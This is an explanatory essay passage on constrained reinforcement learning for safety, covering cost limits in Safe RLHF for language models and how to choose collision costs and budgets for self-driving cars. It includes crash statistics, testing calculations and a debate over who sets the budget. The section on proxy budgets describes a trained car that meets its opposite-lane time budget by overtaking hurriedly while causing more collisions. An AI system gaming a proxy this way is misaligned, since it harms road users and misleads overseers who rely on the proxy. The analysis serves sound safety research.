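With Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost well below 0, but the same cost model classed 23% of answers as unsafe. RePO reduced this to 9% and also scored slightly higher for helpfulness. RePO doesn't meet its stated goal of making every answer safe, and a penalty with a fixed maximum can't guarantee that. Any limit on individual answers also depends on the cost model's accuracy. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the version trained on data from all three rounds misclassified about 14% of answers.

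#### Confidence, tails and individual prompts

Much of the later work keeps the average limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason as Dai and colleagues, that neural networks can't easily keep the cost of every possible answer below 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the average limit with high probability. This guarantee protects against errors in estimating the average, but a model whose answers have costs of −10 and 5 could still pass.

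*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. The goal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that if each model's answers are ranked from least to most harmful, the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any rank. This would rule out lowering the average cost while making the most harmful answers worse.

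The constraint used in training is weaker than dominance. It adds up the cost reductions at the ranks where the new model is better, ignores the ranks where it is worse, and requires the total to exceed a set amount. Suppose the reference model's answers cost 2 half the time and 4 half the time, while the new model's cost −10 and 20. The lower half improves by 12, so the measured improvement is half of that, or 6. The new model can therefore pass even though its most harmful answers are far worse and its average cost has risen from 3 to 5.

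Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version that gives some ranks more weight. If all the weight goes to the most harmful answers, this version compares CVaR, and the new model in this example would fail. They report that their method produced answers that were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, and that it remained competitive in helpfulness.

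Even true dominance would not prevent the new model from doing worse on some prompts. If the reference model gives harmful answers about weapons and the new one gives equally harmful answers about suicide, the two can have identical cost distributions, but a user who asks about suicide is worse off with the new model. Similarly, the car's mixture of policies exposed passengers on a third of its trips to twice the budgeted collision rate.

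Another limitation of Safe RLHF is that changing the balance between helpfulness and harm requires retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) addresses this by leaving the weights unchanged and applying the trade-off while the model generates an answer.

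## Choosing the cost and the budget for a car

A designer defines the cost and chooses the budget, and a constrained method keeps the cost within that budget. If either choice is poor, a car can solve the constrained problem exactly and still drive dangerously.

### Candidate costs

A cost has to vary often enough for the agent to learn from it and rise when the car does more harm. Costs that meet one of these requirements well tend to meet the other poorly.

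| Cost | How often it gives a signal | Main weakness as a measure of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A few times per 100,000 trips | Counts a dent and a death alike |
| Injury-weighted collision | As rarely, and mostly with small values | Depends on the weights |
| Short time to collision | On many trips that end safely | Ignores close following at equal speed |
| Short distance to another vehicle | On most trips in traffic | Counts harmless queues |
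| Time in the opposite lane | On every overtake | Ignores whether anyone is coming |

Collisions vary greatly in severity. Of the 6.18 million crashes that US police recorded in 2024, 72% damaged only property, 27% injured someone and 0.6% killed someone, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). If every collision has a cost of 1, replacing two dents with one fatal crash lowers the total cost.

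Weighting crashes by severity corrects this but makes the expected cost much harder to estimate. Suppose the cost is 1 for a crash that damages only property, 10 for one that injures someone and 1,000 for one that kills someone. With the American mix of crashes, the average cost is about 9.3 per crash, and fatal crashes contribute 63% of it. Estimating the unweighted crash rate to within 10% takes about 100 crashes, but estimating the weighted rate equally well takes about 6,800, because the result depends mainly on how many of the crashes are fatal.

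The designer also has to decide whether to count collisions that other drivers cause. According to Waymo's published figures, nearly half of the injury crashes involving its driverless taxis up to June 2026 were front-to-rear collisions, which can happen because the driver behind did not brake. Counting only at-fault collisions would avoid penalising the car for other drivers' mistakes, but it would also remove any incentive to avoid braking suddenly in front of someone who is following too closely.

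Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. If the car is in the opposite lane 100 metres from a van and the gap is closing at 40 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. A cost of 1 for every second spent below, say, 3 seconds would let the agent learn from near misses. But a car one metre behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, even though it will hit the lorry if the lorry brakes.

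A cost based on distance covers that case, but on its own it ranks a 2-metre gap in a stationary queue as worse than a 20-metre gap at motorway speed. Time in the opposite lane, the cost in the *highway-env* experiments, is easy to measure and gives a signal on every overtake, but it is the same whether the road is empty or a van is approaching.

### How a car can meet a proxy budget and still crash

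The last three costs in the table are proxies for harm, used because harm itself is too rare to learn from. Training favours the policy that earns the most reward within the proxy budget, and that policy may still cause a lot of real harm.

Suppose the car can overtake in two ways, again with invented figures.

| Way of overtaking | Seconds in the opposite lane per trip | Collisions per 100,000 trips | Minutes saved per trip |
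|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Hurried | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The patient car waits for a long gap and leaves plenty of room behind and in front of the lorry. The hurried car accepts short gaps, pulls out late and cuts in early, so it spends less time in the opposite lane. With a budget of 6 seconds, both ways of overtaking stay within the budget, and the agent learns the hurried one because it saves more time.

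An operator who notices the collisions might tighten the budget to 5 seconds. That rules out patient overtaking on every trip but allows hurried overtaking. With a budget of 2 seconds, the best policy overtakes hurriedly on half of all trips and follows the lorry on the rest. It causes 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, still twice as many as a car that always overtakes patiently.

Calibrating the proxy on past data doesn't solve the problem. If the records come from patient driving, they show one collision per 600,000 seconds in the opposite lane, so a budget of 6 seconds per trip appears to allow one collision per 100,000 trips. The hurried car has one collision per 100,000 seconds, six times the recorded rate. The link between the proxy and the harm held for the drivers in the records, but training has made the car drive differently from them.

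A budget of zero seconds would prevent these overtakes, but the car could still run into the back of the lorry without leaving its lane. Adding a distance cost with its own budget would help prevent that. Each extra proxy addresses one way of causing harm at low cost, but the designer can only add proxies for the ways they have thought of. Someone therefore has to count actual collisions after training, whichever cost the agent learned from.

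### Cost limits in recent driving studies

Recent driving research uses explicit cost limits. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and carries out only the first part of each plan. The paper formulates the learning problem as a constrained MDP with a Lagrange multiplier.

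*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) sets out three ways to apply a cost threshold to a self-driving car:

- The ordinary Lagrangian method has a single multiplier and limits the average cost.
- Feasible Actor Critic learns a separate multiplier for every state, so the price of risk can be high beside an oncoming van and low on an empty road. It aims to keep the expected cost within the threshold from each state.
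- A safety layer corrects each action after the policy has chosen it. It predicts how the next cost depends on the action, then makes the smallest change that keeps the prediction within the threshold.

For the safety layer, suppose the last cost was 0.1, each unit of acceleration adds 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2, the predicted cost is 0.7, so the layer reduces the acceleration to 1.33. The same threshold limits the average cost over runs in the first method, the future cost from each state in the second, and the cost of a single step in the third. A regulator therefore learns very little from a budget of 0.5 unless the developer also explains what quantity it limits.

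In racing, the limits can come from physics. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses one cost for yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates, and another for sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going. Each cost has its own automatically adjusted multiplier. The limits mark the region in which the tyres can still hold the car on its course, so setting them doesn't require a moral judgement about how much skidding to allow. However, a car can stay within these limits and still hit another car.

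The budget a developer states may differ from the one that training enforces. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with groups of agents rather than road traffic, counts a collision whenever two agents come within a set distance and aims for zero. It also caps the multiplier, which it says limits the multiplier's influence in practice. In the running example, only a λ of 4 or more keeps the car behind the lorry. With β = 0 and λ capped at 0.5, the car would keep taking any gap and have 4 collisions per 100,000 trips, however long it trained.

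None of this work establishes that any car on public roads drives under such a budget. Waymo's crash figures do not establish it either, because they record what its cars did, not how Waymo trained them. Waymo describes the figures as a retrospective check and says it uses a separate safety case to assess whether its cars are ready.

### From a crash rate to a budget

A designer could start from the risk that people already accept on the road. US police recorded 6,180,241 crashes in 2024 over 3,294,031 million vehicle miles, or 1.88 crashes per million miles. This understates how often a given car crashes, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. The National Safety Council (NSC) estimates that those crashes involved about 10.9 million vehicles, or 3.32 vehicles per million miles.

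The running example counts collisions per trip, so the conversion also needs the length of a trip. Americans made 227 billion driving trips in 2022 and covered 2.8 trillion miles, according to the AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey*, an average of 12.3 miles. The expected number of collisions per trip is therefore

3.32 × 12.3 / 1,000,000 = 0.000041

or 4.1 per 100,000 trips. By coincidence, this is almost exactly the invented cost of overtaking in any gap. The table converts other rates in the same way.

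| What counts | Rate per million miles | Expected number per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in any US crash, including unreported ones, 2024 | 7.07 | 8.7 |
| Vehicles in police-reported US crashes, 2024 | 3.32 | 4.1 |
| Vehicles in police-reported US injury crashes, 2024 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| US road deaths, January to June 2026 | 0.0102 | 0.013 |
| Waymo injury crashes, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
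| Human benchmark for Waymo's areas, injury crashes | 3.77 | 4.6 |

NHTSA's early estimate of the death rate, reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in about 8 million trips.

The definition of a crash alone can double the budget, since fewer than half of the vehicles in NSC's total were in crashes reported to the police. The definition for driverless cars is even broader, because their operators must report any contact that causes damage. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles Waymo's filings in California, shows 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025. This is not directly comparable with the lower human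 figure of 4.1, because the two numbers count different things.

Where the car drives matters as much. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about four times the national injury rate, partly because it excludes motorways, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The benchmark also varies by city, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a budget that matched human drivers would be 2.4 injury crashes per 100,000 trips in Phoenix and 8.3 in San Francisco.

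#### Robotaxi rates as a stricter standard

Peer-reviewed comparisons support a lower figure than the human average. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with a human benchmark and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80, a reduction of 85%. The Waymo rate is about 0.5 injury crashes per 100,000 trips, but it is based on only three crashes. One more would have made the reduction 80%, the figure *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives for the same study.

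A larger peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and splits the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's more recent figures in the table cover 271.3 million miles and use similar methods, but the company publishes them itself. It acknowledges that no comparison with human drivers is perfect, because the two sets of crash data differ in what they include.

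The human average is also a lenient target because it includes drunk drivers. Crashes involving them accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024. Leaving those deaths out lowers that year's rate from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles.

#### Long trips, short trips and single manoeuvres

A fixed budget per trip allows too many collisions on short trips. If each trip is 3 miles, a budget of 4.1 collisions per 100,000 trips allows 13.7 per million miles, four times the human rate. Short trips are common. The Department of Energy's *On-Road Passenger Trips Over 75 Miles* (2024) reports that 73.1% of US passenger trips in 2022 were 10 miles or less. A budget-conditioned policy can avoid this problem by taking a budget proportional to the route's length, such as 1 collision per 100,000 trips for 3 miles and 10 per 100,000 for 30 miles.

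The whole-trip figure also covers collisions of every kind, so overtaking should get only part of it. Head-on collisions make up about 3% of the airbag crashes in Waymo's human benchmark. If overtaking received 3% of a budget of 4.1 collisions per 100,000 trips, its share would be 0.12. The car behind the lorry could then overtake on only 12% of trips, always in long gaps, and would save an average of 29 seconds instead of 4 minutes. Head-on collisions may well make up a larger share on country roads than on the city streets where Waymo operates, so a designer would need crash data for the relevant kind of road.

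### Checking that a car meets its budget

The earlier figure of about 150,000 collision-free trips for a budget of 2 per 100,000 comes from a short calculation. If the true rate per trip is p, the chance of n trips without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

n ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.00002, this comes to 1.8 million miles at the average trip length. A tester who allows no collisions will reject most cars that should pass. Allowing some collisions makes the test fairer but also longer.

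| Collisions allowed | Trips needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 22% |
| 5 | 526,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 848,000 | 77% |

Death rates are much harder to check. It takes about 294 million miles without a death to support a claim that the rate is below the current 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles would fall just short of that, even if nobody had died in them.

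A very unsafe car, by contrast, fails quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A car that crashes this often has a 95% chance of crashing at least once in 1,000 miles of testing. A short independent test can keep the worst systems off the road, though it can't show that a system meets a budget of 2 per 100,000.

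These numbers also hold only if the car and the traffic stay the same throughout the test. After a software update that changes how the car drives, the earlier trips are weaker evidence about the new policy. A budget-conditioned policy needs more testing, because we can learn little about its collision rate at a budget of 4 from its behaviour at a budget of 1. Testing five budgets to the same standard takes five times as many trips.

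Proxy budgets take far fewer trips to check. If time in the opposite lane has a standard deviation of 42 seconds, as it did for the more erratic policy in the previous section, fewer than 2,000 trips are enough to estimate its average with a standard error of 1 second. But certifying a car on the proxy would pass the hurried car in the example above.

### Who should set the number

Leurent compares adjustable caution to a slider that the system's designer controls. A manufacturer could instead fix the level of caution, or let the fleet operator or the passenger set it. Letting passengers choose has some appeal, since they know how much of a hurry they are in and share the danger.

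Many of the people at risk are outside the car. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up 38% of those killed on US roads in 2024, according to NHTSA. In crashes involving large lorries, 83% of those killed were not in the lorry. An operator who set a lorry's budget would mostly be choosing a level of risk for other people, which is a good reason for a public authority to set at least the upper limit.

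Regulators could add a numerical limit to procedures they already have. In a letter of August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission ruled on Waymo's request for approval of an updated passenger safety plan, which covered new areas of the state and a new vehicle. The commission also collects trip and collision counts, so anyone can calculate the collision rate per 100,000 trips. A regulator could limit that rate and let the company choose the costs and budgets used in training. The company would then bear the risk that its training costs were poor proxies for collisions.

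#### The objection to licensing harm

Many people would object to any such number. Human drivers are not permitted a set number of collisions, and a company that writes β = 2 into its software has accepted in advance that strangers will be hurt so that its passengers can save time. Leurent opens his thesis with a related disagreement in moral philosophy. Utilitarians would weigh the harm against the benefits, while deontologists judge an act by rules and may hold that some risks are wrong to impose on others whatever the benefit.

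The usual reply is that declining to set a number for acceptable collisions doesn't prevent them. In the running example, a designer who sets λ at 0.5 instead of 1 permits four times as many collisions without writing the figure down. Knox and colleagues found that published rewards implied the crash rates of drunk teenagers, which suggests how high an unstated rate can be. A rule such as "never pull out with less than 200 metres of clear road" also implies a collision rate, because other drivers can speed or swerve.

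This reply is convincing about whether there is a number, but it doesn't fully justify expressing that number as a budget. A penalty counts every collision against the policy, whereas a budget makes the car indifferent to collisions below the limit. An optimal policy uses its whole budget whenever that brings more reward, so the limit works as an allowance. Someone who objects to an allowance of harm is therefore objecting to a real difference between the two methods.

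A designer can meet much of the objection by using both a penalty and a budget. Suppose the car maximises J_r − λJ_c with λ = 1, and must also keep J_c within a budget of 2. Overtaking only in long gaps scores 4 − 1 = 3, while the mixture that uses the full budget scores 4.67 − 2 = 2.67. The car therefore overtakes only in long gaps, with 1 expected collision per 100,000 trips, although the budget allows 2. If the designer sets λ too low, the budget still caps the expected number of collisions. However, the designer now has to defend both λ and the budget in public.
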